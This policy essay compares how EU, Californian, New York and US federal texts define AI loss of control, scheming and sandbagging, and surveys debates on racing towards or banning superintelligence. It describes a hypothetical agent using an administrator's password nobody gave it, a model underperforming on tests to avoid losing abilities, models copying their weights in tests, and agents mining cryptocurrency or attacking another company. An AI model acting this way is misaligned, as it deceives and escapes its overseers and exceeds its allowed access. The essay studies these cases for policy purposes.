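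The briefing also introduced peers to "scheming" and "sandbagging", a word that card players use for hiding a strong hand. An AI system sandbags if it underperforms on a test to conceal what it can do. The Library reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, that would become a serious risk. It also cited the AI Security Institute's report of December 2025, which found that some of the capabilities needed to undermine human control were improving. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath quoted the same report's worst case, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems" (Hansard).

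A report filed after an irreversible catastrophe would come too late to help, so lawmakers needed a smaller event to trigger the reporting duty, but they had no agreed description of one. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found concerns that ranged from present-day risks to existential ones, and from a model rapidly copying itself elsewhere to people gradually losing their influence. In July 2025, RAND recommended in a study for the British government that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, later complained that policymakers still lacked a shared understanding of "loss of control", even though the term was already in California's law.

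### Five texts compared

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how companies with the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

California's governor signed SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) on 29 September 2025. On the same day, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. In December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. She did so only after legislators agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment,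 the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original definitions with California's.

California's wording reached Congress in July 2026, when Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill is separate from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act but draws on it, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

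| Text | Defined term | Conduct covered | Main duty | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | "Loss of control" | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Assess and reduce the risk; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | None in the code; the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
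| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | Includes loss of control that kills or injures someone, and deception that subverts the developer's controls and shows increased catastrophic risk | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | "Critical safety incident" | Same as California | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
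| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "Loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior" | Seven kinds of conduct, including breaking operators' rules; separately, behaviour to deceive designers or operators | Take part in Energy Department tests | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025; not law |
| FRONTIER Act | "Critical safety incident" | Includes any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, and deception as in California | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million a day | Introduced July 2026; not law |

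Only the EU code and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill define loss of control, and their definitions differ widely. The EU code requires that people lose an ability, while the Senate bill requires only that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which includes a chatbot writing 120 words when its user asked for 100.

The bill's definition ends with a seventh kind of conduct, in which a system "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". A court might infer from "otherwise" that the first six must be harmful too, but the bill doesn't say so. The definition's breadth matters less than it would in a reporting law, because the Energy Department would use it to decide what to measure. The resulting statistics could still be alarming. If the department announced thousands of loss-of-control scenarios, few readers would guess that in many of them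 a system had merely disobeyed an instruction.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) grades events by severity and duration, from "deviation" to "strict" loss of control. A legislature could attach a different duty to each grade.

While California's version was still a bill, amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The FRONTIER Act omits that limit for loss of control and for unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

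### An agent with someone else's password

Suppose a retailer asks an AI agent to compile its monthly sales report. The agent runs on a model large enough that all five texts cover it. The agent's account can't open one of the files, so it uses an administrator's password that nobody gave it and finishes the report. Nobody is hurt, and the retailer finds out a week later.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the agent's use of another person's account is a loss-of-control scenario if the retailer had a rule against it, whatever the agent's reasons. Those reasons do matter to whether the agent was scheming, which the bill defines as behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators". The agent clearly wasn't scheming if it mentioned the password when it delivered the report. Otherwise, an investigator would have to decide whether it was concealing something or had just written a short summary.

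Under the EU code, the retailer has not lost control, because it can still stop the agent. But the episode is relevant to the developer's risk assessment, because the code lists "misalignment with human intent" and "lawlessness" among the possible sources of risk. It defines lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person would have in the same situation. The developer would have five days to report the episode if it was a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 if the agent had infringed customers' legal rights to privacy. If nothing serious happened but easily could have, the code calls the episode a "near miss", which the developer need mention only if it is connected to a serious incident.

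In California the developer would not have to report the incident. Nobody was injured, and the agent got around the retailer's controls, while the clause on deception covers only a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's own controls.

The answer might change if the agent had been working inside the AI company, had used an engineer's password and had then given a false account of what it did, but only if the company concluded that the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One stolen password would rarely show a materially increased risk of harm on that scale. New York's law leads to the same answers but sets a shorter deadline.

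An early print of the bill in the New York State Senate might have covered the original episode. Its list of incidents included a frontier model acting on its own in a way that no user had asked for, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The break-in might have qualified because the retailer had asked only for a report. The developer would have had to judge the risk but not whether the agent had been honest, and the definition did not require that anyone be hurt.

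The FRONTIER Act is the hardest to apply, because it covers any "loss of control of such model" without defining the phrase. In ordinary English, a driver who skids for a second has lost control of the car, so a judge might say the same of the retailer's agent. The developer's lawyers would reply that the retailer could have stopped the agent at any time. If a developer failed to report the event for 30 days after the deadline and a court later decided that it was reportable, the penalty could reach $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. Developers would probably report anything doubtful, and officials might struggle to find the serious cases.

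None of the five texts requires the retailer to report anything. A developer may never learn what its model did on a customer's computers, although companies that sign the EU code promise to make it easier for users to tell them.

### Conduct that officials can check

One large advantage of the legal definitions over the forum terms is that they describe behavior people can check. An inspector can find out whether a model altered a safety setting without permission or interfered with a shutdown, but can't inspect a company for a future treacherous turn. Testers can give 20 models the same task, with the same locked file, and count how many open the file. A company can tell its staff in writing what to report and to whom.

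Most of these acts can be established without knowing what goals the model had, if any. McCallum likewise set intent aside when he said that AI might never "mean" harm. Terms like "scheming", however, make the model's goals relevant again. The Senate bill's definition includes a system "hiding its true capabilities and objectives", which presupposes that the system has objectives and that they differ from the ones it displays.

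Courts routinely infer people's intentions from their conduct. A jury may conclude that someone who wiped a door handle meant to hide a burglary, because jurors know why people do such things. They know much less about why a language model produces a particular statement. If a model states that it used its own account, it may be covering its tracks, or it may be writing the sentence because reports in its training data usually contain one like it. Engineers can read the reasoning that some models write before answering, but this text does not always reflect what produced the answer.

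Tests for sandbagging can produce useful evidence without settling whether a model meant to hide its abilities. In December 2024 Apollo reported an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did multiplication problems. It got 99 per cent right when it had a reason to do well, but 34 per cent on similar problems when the documents it was given indicated that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. A regulator could write a rule about a gap of that kind, and the rule would work whatever the model's intent.

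The EU code comes close to this approach. It defines deception as behaviour that will "systematically produce false beliefs in others", and gives the example of a model that detects a test and underperforms. This definition removes most of the guesswork about motives, but it is too broad, because a thermometer that always reads two degrees low also systematically produces false beliefs. The drafters seem to have been uneasy about mental language, since they put "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks in their list of tendencies that might make a model dangerous.

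California's law also brings in intention by comparing models with people. One kind of catastrophic risk involves a model acting without meaningful supervision in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Theft normally requires an intention to steal. If an AI agent moves a customer's money into the wrong account, a person who did the same might have been stealing or might have misread a number. To apply the clause, officials have to decide what that imagined person intended.

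Readers tend to supply the intention that the statute leaves out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the deception clause as covering a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards". The word "deliberately" is not in the statute, which refers to "deceptive techniques" used to subvert controls. A developer's lawyers could argue that the two wordings mean the same thing, and that the developer had nothing to report without proof of a deliberate act.

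Congress could avoid much of this trouble by deleting "scheming behavior" from the Senate bill. The bill's definition of loss of control already covers a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", and a separate provision covers attempts. The deletion would mainly leave out hidden capabilities, which the bill could define by a difference in test scores. Investigators could still conclude that a model had been scheming, but a company's duties would not depend on that finding.

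### What the definitions leave out

California's deception clause does not cover deception in tests designed to bring it out. This exception makes some sense, because a company might run fewer safety tests if it had to report every deception they revealed. But most of the evidence for scheming comes from such tests, including the blackmail test, so the state will hear only about deception that somebody happens to notice outside them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, is meant to have the government run tests and collect the results. The two approaches would work better together than alone.

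From 1 January 2027, California's law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. A low number of incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that models were behaving well, that developers had missed incidents, or that the definition excluded nearly everything they saw.

The American reporting laws also count most incidents, apart from deception, only if they cause an injury. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near misses, because a near miss can reveal the same fault as a collision. California's loss-of-control clause does not cover a model that briefly escapes its developer's control and does no damage, even though such an escape would be a useful warning.

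The official reports described two ways to lose control, but the legal texts almost entirely omit one of them, passive loss of control. If a hospital let an AI system plan its operations for so long that nobody on the staff could do the job, no clause in the American texts would apply, because the system would have evaded nothing and obeyed every instruction. Baroness Kidron's warning in the Lords was about this kind of dependence. The EU code's main definition could cover the hospital if the staff had lost the ability to change or stop the system, but nearly all the causes the code lists are things a model does.

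### The claim that an AI programme had "escaped"

On 29 January 2026 Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, told the Lords of "an instance where an AI programme has escaped autonomously on to the internet". Hansard records no name, date or source for this, and no later speaker supplied one. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied in general terms that the government was monitoring AI's cyber capabilities.

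Several events known by then resemble it. In tests that Apollo published in December 2024, some models tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server, but the server was part of the test and nothing left the test environment. Two other speakers in the debate mentioned a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected in September 2025. Anthropic's model did most of the work, but people had chosen the targets and started the campaign.

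The closest match may be a paper by researchers working with the Chinese company Alibaba, which was first posted at the end of December 2025 but which most newspapers did not cover until March. The researchers reported that an agent in training had connected over the internet to an outside computer without instructions to do so, and had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. But the agent was still running on the company's machines, where its owners could stop it.

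"Escaped" could describe an agent that goes online without permission, or a model that copies its weights to computers its owner does not control and keeps running there. The alignment community fears the second much more. No public evidence from before the debate shows that a model had copied itself this way outside a test, and the Library's account of expert opinion a month earlier is evidence against it. Baroness Neville-Jones was therefore, at best, loosely describing a less serious event.

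She concluded only that companies should have to report what they were doing with AI and submit to audits. Existing law would do little even about a real escape. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious breach in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The early New York print counted the "escape" of a model's weights as an incident if it met the print's test of increased risk. California's law covers the removal of weights only if somebody dies or is injured, so if a model copied itself across the internet without harming anyone, its developer would have nothing to report unless the deception clause applied.

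The FRONTIER Act would close that gap. In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. He was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

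## Superintelligence as the reason for a ban and for a race

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed up to 20 years in prison for breaking a ban on superintelligence. The same week, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". An old argument in the alignment community supports both positions. According to this argument, machines far more capable than people would give overwhelming power to whoever controls them, or would hold that power themselves if nobody controls them.

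### Good's change of mind

I. J. Good began the 1965 paper that introduced the "intelligence explosion" by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a short autobiographical note from 1998, quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because competition between countries would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

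In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described the speed of an intelligence explosion with a simple formula:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort and skill applied to improving it, and *R* is how hard it is to improve. Once the system does most of the research on itself, *O* grows in proportion to *I*. If *R* stays the same, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If improvements get easier, each doubling takes less time than the last. If they get harder in step with intelligence, growth is only linear and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so "explosion" would be a poor description. Researchers disagree about which case best describes AI research.

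The value of a lead depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose, as a simplification, that AI ability is a single number that doubles every *d* months in each of two countries, and that one country is six months ahead. The leader's AI is then 2^(6/*d*) times as capable as its rival's. With a doubling time of a year, that is about 1.4 times, which the rival could probably tolerate. With a doubling time of one month, it is 64 times. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder might be a company, a government or the AI system itself.

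Someone who believes this has a strong reason to build the machine first if they think the winner could control it, and an equally strong reason to stop everyone, including their own side, if they think nobody could. For the many people who are unsure, the choice depends on how likely they think control is.

Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to race or stop. Controlling the first superintelligence is worth 10 to the winner and −10 to the loser, while losing control of it costs each country 100. If *p* is the chance of losing control, and each country is equally likely to win when both race, A can expect these results:

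| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0 | −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* |
| A races | 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* | −100*p* |

If B races, A does better by racing too, unless disaster is certain. If B stops, A does better by racing only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Above that, each country would rather stop if it could be sure that the other had stopped. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone can build AI as fast as possible and still sincerely want an agreement to stop. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took roughly this position at Davos in January 2026, when he said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it.

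The table also assumes that racing doesn't make either side less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman argued in a 2013 paper that racing would make teams less careful, because a team that skimps on safety is more likely to finish first. If *p* is 10 per cent when B builds alone, A's expected payoff from stopping is −19. If haste raises *p* above 19 per cent when both race, A does better by stopping, even though B continues.

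### The Manhattan Project proposal

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024, and two months later he published a 165-page essay, "Situational Awareness". It argued that AI could "strikingly plausibly" do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies, which might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. Aschenbrenner thought the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he expected the US government to take charge of building it by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project.

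Aschenbrenner called controlling AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem. He wanted a long American lead partly so that the leader could use some of it to work on safety. A two-month lead would leave no time for that. His argument for a race therefore depends on the hope that a few extra months of research would be enough, for which he gave reasons for optimism but no proof.

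On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a similar idea first among its recommendations for the year. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies the highest priority rating. The commission defined AGI as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which most people in the field would call superintelligence.

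There seems to be no public evidence that the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner. They could have, since people in Washington were discussing his essay that summer, but the comparison was already common there. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond had called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, and in July 2024 the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. The shared phrase therefore doesn't show that the commission borrowed from Aschenbrenner. Its choice of AGI as the goal is slightly stronger evidence, because Trump's allies had asked for military technology in general.

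The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had not shown that China's government was racing to build AGI. The history of the atomic bomb gives this objection some force. American scientists began their work because they feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he learned this, but nearly everyone else kept working on the bomb.

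The Manhattan Project is also weak evidence that the first country to get a new weapon gains decisive power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and in that time the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and built its own bomb with the help of stolen designs. An advocate of racing could reply that superintelligence would be far more useful than a few bombs. That may well be true, but then the Manhattan Project is only a guide to how a government might build superintelligence, not to what would happen next.

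### The House hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The title implied a race, but in his opening statement the most senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, showed a clip of Chinese robot dogs and then one of a rogue AI army, which he attributed to *The Matrix*. According to thezvi, he also cited a plan by OpenAI's former chief scientist to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Krishnamoorthi said nobody should release such a system, American or Chinese, "until we know it's safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

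Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that there were two races. In the first, the United States and China were competing for markets and military strength. The second was a race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because any country that built such a system might lose control of it. Beall wanted the United States to win the first race but suggested limited talks with China about the second, including how each side could check what the other was doing. This position lets a lawmaker be tough on China without claiming that an American superintelligence would be safe.

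Jack Clark of Anthropic tried to combine the two. He said that winning the race was necessary but "not sufficient", because the winner also had to get safety right. He also said that powerful AI might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. When Representative Dusty Johnson asked about the trade-off between safety and speed, Clark answered that people buy cars because they have airbags and seat belts. Better brakes do help sell cars, and reliability probably helps sell AI systems, but the danger in Beall's second race might appear only after a company has beaten its competitors, when customers can no longer punish it for carelessness.

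Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and asked Clark about the comparison to the Manhattan Project. Clark accepted the comparison to the extent that the work should happen in America, but pointed out that private companies were doing it. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, drew a different conclusion from the same rivalry and asked what an agreement like the Geneva Conventions might cover. Beall answered first with missile systems and autonomous weapons, and ran out of time when he reached superintelligence.

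thezvi found most of the hearing dispiriting, because many members treated winning as the goal without explaining what it would consist of. For some it seemed to mean selling more chips and AI services abroad than China does. That sort of lead matters to American companies, but it is not the decisive power that Torres had in mind, and a company that sells the most AI services need not be the first to build a superintelligence.

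### The Lords debate of 29 January 2026

In Britain, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers what plans they had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He said he was "no Luddite" and congratulated the government on a scheme to bring AI experts into public services. He based his argument for a treaty on the race to build superintelligence. Companies had made it their explicit goal, he said, and each felt compelled to move faster because its competitors did. Military powers also wanted an advantage, but any of them might lose control of its infrastructure or weapons, which was in no country's interest. In effect, he assumed the case in the table where each side would stop if the other did.

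Ten others spoke, including the minister, and four of them backed a moratorium or ban. Lord Strasburger feared an intelligence explosion, but he also feared that a small group might use an obedient superintelligence to concentrate power, or that a state might use it for surveillance so thorough that a repressive regime could last for generations. A race is therefore risky for most people even if the winner keeps control of the superintelligence, unless they trust the winner.

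The Bishop of Hereford called for a moratorium until machines had wisdom and love, which could take a very long time. Baroness Foster asked the government to lead an international effort, perhaps beginning with the Commonwealth, and cited a statement calling for a prohibition, signed by 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 others. Lord Clement-Jones had joined a similar appeal. He criticised ministers for regulating how people use AI instead of how companies develop it, arguing that nobody could regulate the use of a system "more intelligent than the regulator".

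Baroness Neville-Jones agreed with Lord Hunt about the danger and called a moratorium "highly desirable", but did not think one was possible in the short term. She said that while President Trump was in office, the United States would not regulate AI and would more likely obstruct others who tried. She wanted Britain to act alone where it could, for instance by requiring researchers to tell the government what they were doing.

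Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He said he reached this view after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, but he did not explain it in his four-minute speech. Unlike Baroness Neville-Jones's objection, his did not depend on who was president. He also noted that experts disagree about how close superintelligence is. Geoffrey Hinton thinks it may be near, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, thinks it is a long way off and that nobody will build it from language models.

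Lord Patel, a doctor, also said that moratoriums would not work. He preferred cooperation with countries that already regulate AI, such as South Korea and Australia, because a general halt might delay treatments for disease. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara opposed any plan to "suppress" superintelligence because he saw inquiry as part of human nature. He asked instead how Ofcom, which was already struggling with online safety, could cope with superintelligence.

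Lord Markham argued for racing. He expected a "winner-takes-all world" and feared a one-sided moratorium that would restrict the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda continued. But Lord Hunt had asked about an international moratorium, and nobody in the debate proposed that the West should stop alone. Lord Markham's argument is therefore an objection to a badly enforced treaty, a point Lord Tarassenko also made. Lord Markham also seems to have assumed that a Western superintelligence would do what the West wanted, although he had said a minute earlier that "we all understand the dangers" of AI that pursues its own aims.

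The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not mention a moratorium or superintelligence in her reply. According to Hansard, she said that existing regulators would deal with most AI at the point of use, that she could not "speculate on any further legislation", and that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years. She ended with a mild version of the argument for a race, saying that Britain's ambition to lead in developing AI would "keep us safest of all" because it matters who builds the models. She did not answer Lord Hunt's question directly, but her reply suggested that the government did not favour a moratorium.

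### Sanders's ban and Trump's new name

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and released it on 23 September. Its immediate background was a July incident in which about a thousand AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders quotes one of the messages, "We should obey collective", and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

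The bill would permanently ban the development of superintelligence, pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. A company that broke the rules could face a "corporate death penalty". Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

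*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any system that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to what the alignment community fears. Press reports shortened the first to AI that exceeds human ability, but it would also cover a system that only matched people, which most specialists call AGI. The commission that wanted a Manhattan Project had swapped the terms the other way, using "AGI" for what it described as superintelligence. Under the summary's first definition, a prosecutor might argue that leading models in 2026 already qualify because they match people across a broad range of tasks.

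The earlier Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate also uses "match or exceed", but it describes superintelligence more narrowly, as a system that can also work by itself for long periods and might modify itself to get around human control. Sanders and Casar may have adapted this text and dropped the other conditions.

Casar said that the bill would not stop all AI, and hoped the technology would bring medical breakthroughs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Models sold since 2025 have deceived people in tests, so the ban could cover most chatbots now in use unless the full text sets a high threshold for deception.

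Trump was meanwhile giving the word a much broader meaning. In mid-September he asked his followers on social media to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he preferred "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, also quotes him as adding that "we have to be careful". Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, and the leaders who spoke after him went on saying "artificial intelligence", according to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

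A week later he made the change official with an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It told federal agencies to use the new name and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The Pentagon had adopted the term by November, though some experts thought it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). In early December agencies were still using both names, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), which also mentions a White House competition for children to explore "super intelligence".

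The order is unusual among the cases in the official record because it was a decision about a word. Trump uses the word as praise for existing technology, so the order does not show that he had adopted the alignment community's idea. Officials who must call every AI system superintelligence have no short name for what Sanders wants to ban, and a proposal to ban superintelligence now sounds to an American civil servant like a proposal to ban AI. A race for superintelligence could likewise mean almost any spending on computers.

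### From "pause" to "pace"

The open letter of March 2023 called on AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies did not quickly agree to pause. The companies did not agree, and no government imposed a moratorium.

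The letter's wording reappeared in March 2026, when Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of large AI data centres. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote the letter at length. They also quote the October 2025 statement for a prohibition on superintelligence, which Baroness Foster mentioned in the Lords, and Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". But the moratorium would stop only construction, and it would last until Congress had passed laws on safety and other matters, including jobs, electricity bills and union labour. Meanwhile, a company could train a more powerful model in its existing data centres. The letter had called for nearly the opposite, a short pause in training with no limit on construction.

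By the summer of 2026 many people inside the industry had switched to the verb "pace". In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Borenstein reports that in September António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for the "responsible pacing of AI".

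Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who opposes a general pause, set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

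| Text | What it asks for | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Develop the means to slow automated AI research | Left to those who use the tools |
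| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | The pause when new rules exist; the ban never |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Test models, and wait before using a much stronger one to build the next | Each wait after perhaps 60 to 90 days |

A wait of this kind would interfere little with ordinary progress but would greatly slow an intelligence explosion. If a company takes six months to build each generation, a three-month wait makes the cycle nine months long and slows progress by a third. If AI researchers cut the building time to one month, the same wait makes the cycle four months long and slows progress by three-quarters. But the proposal depends on somebody deciding which models are "much stronger", and on three months being long enough for evaluators to find what is wrong with them.

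"Pace" is an easier word than "pause" for a company to accept, because any speed counts as a pace and a company could say it was pacing the frontier without changing anything. Outsiders can tell fairly easily whether a company has paused its training, but they can't tell whether it has paced itself unless they know how fast it would otherwise have gone.

Daniel Kokotajlo made this complaint to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He told senators that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk had all agreed on the need to pace the frontier but "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". As a test, he said that if the companies were really slowing down, the trend lines of their progress towards automating AI research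 would bend downwards.

The day after Trump's order, Kokotajlo used "superintelligence" in its older sense, for AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. He gave about even odds that companies would automate all of AI research by the end of 2028. He said people are now like managers with AI employees, but after that automation they would be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, dependent on the AI's own explanations of what was happening. He also expected people to get much worse at noticing misaligned AI systems, because the systems increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, and they are rapidly becoming better than people at hacking, which could help them hide evidence.

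The race he described was between Anthropic and OpenAI, not between the United States and China. This matters to Lord Markham's objection because one government can regulate both companies without a treaty. That government would still have to consider how much of their lead over Chinese companies it was willing to give up.

Instead of a ban, Kokotajlo recommended much more openness about incidents, because METR, an independent evaluator, had been allowed to investigate only one and had just six days on OpenAI's premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park while the owners refused to discuss the other dinosaur escapes. He also proposed moving computing power away from AI research. By recent estimates, both companies use about half of their computing power for that research. He suggested reducing the share to a figure such as 10 per cent, with the rest going to customers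 and safety work.

That would cut the computing power for research to a fifth. If a company's total computing power doubled every year, its research would have as much as before in about 2.3 years (2^2.3 is roughly 5). The loss might also be smaller than it looks, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first, and the company could earn money from the freed capacity and buy more chips. A legislator should therefore treat the cut as a delay. Its advantage is that inspectors could measure it, provided they could tell research from other work, but companies would have an incentive to mislabel their research.

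### Doubts about a single scale of intelligence

Supporters of a race and supporters of a ban usually picture intelligence as a quantity that a machine can have more of than any person. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, rejected this picture before a Lords committee on 12 September 2023. He said there is "no form of universal intelligence that can ever dominate", and that human intelligence is just the form that people use. According to the transcript in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), he also did not much like the term "artificial intelligence". He preferred "human analogue machine", after the MONIAC, a device that modelled the British economy with water flowing between tanks. He thought a language model similarly imitates human thought by reconstructing the language that people have written.

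Lawrence has elsewhere argued that AGI makes no more sense than an "artificial general vehicle", because the best vehicle depends on the journey. This is a good reason to distrust phrases like "level 5 intelligence", and a court would struggle to apply a definition such as "exceeds human cognition". The danger remains, however, because an AI system could be better than people at programming, persuasion and planning without being higher on any single scale. Similarly, a country with better ships, aircraft and lorries than its enemy has a large military advantage, even though no vehicle is best for every journey. Progress since 2023 is also evidence against the idea that each ability needs a separate kind of machine, because the same general-purpose models now do skilled work in many fields.

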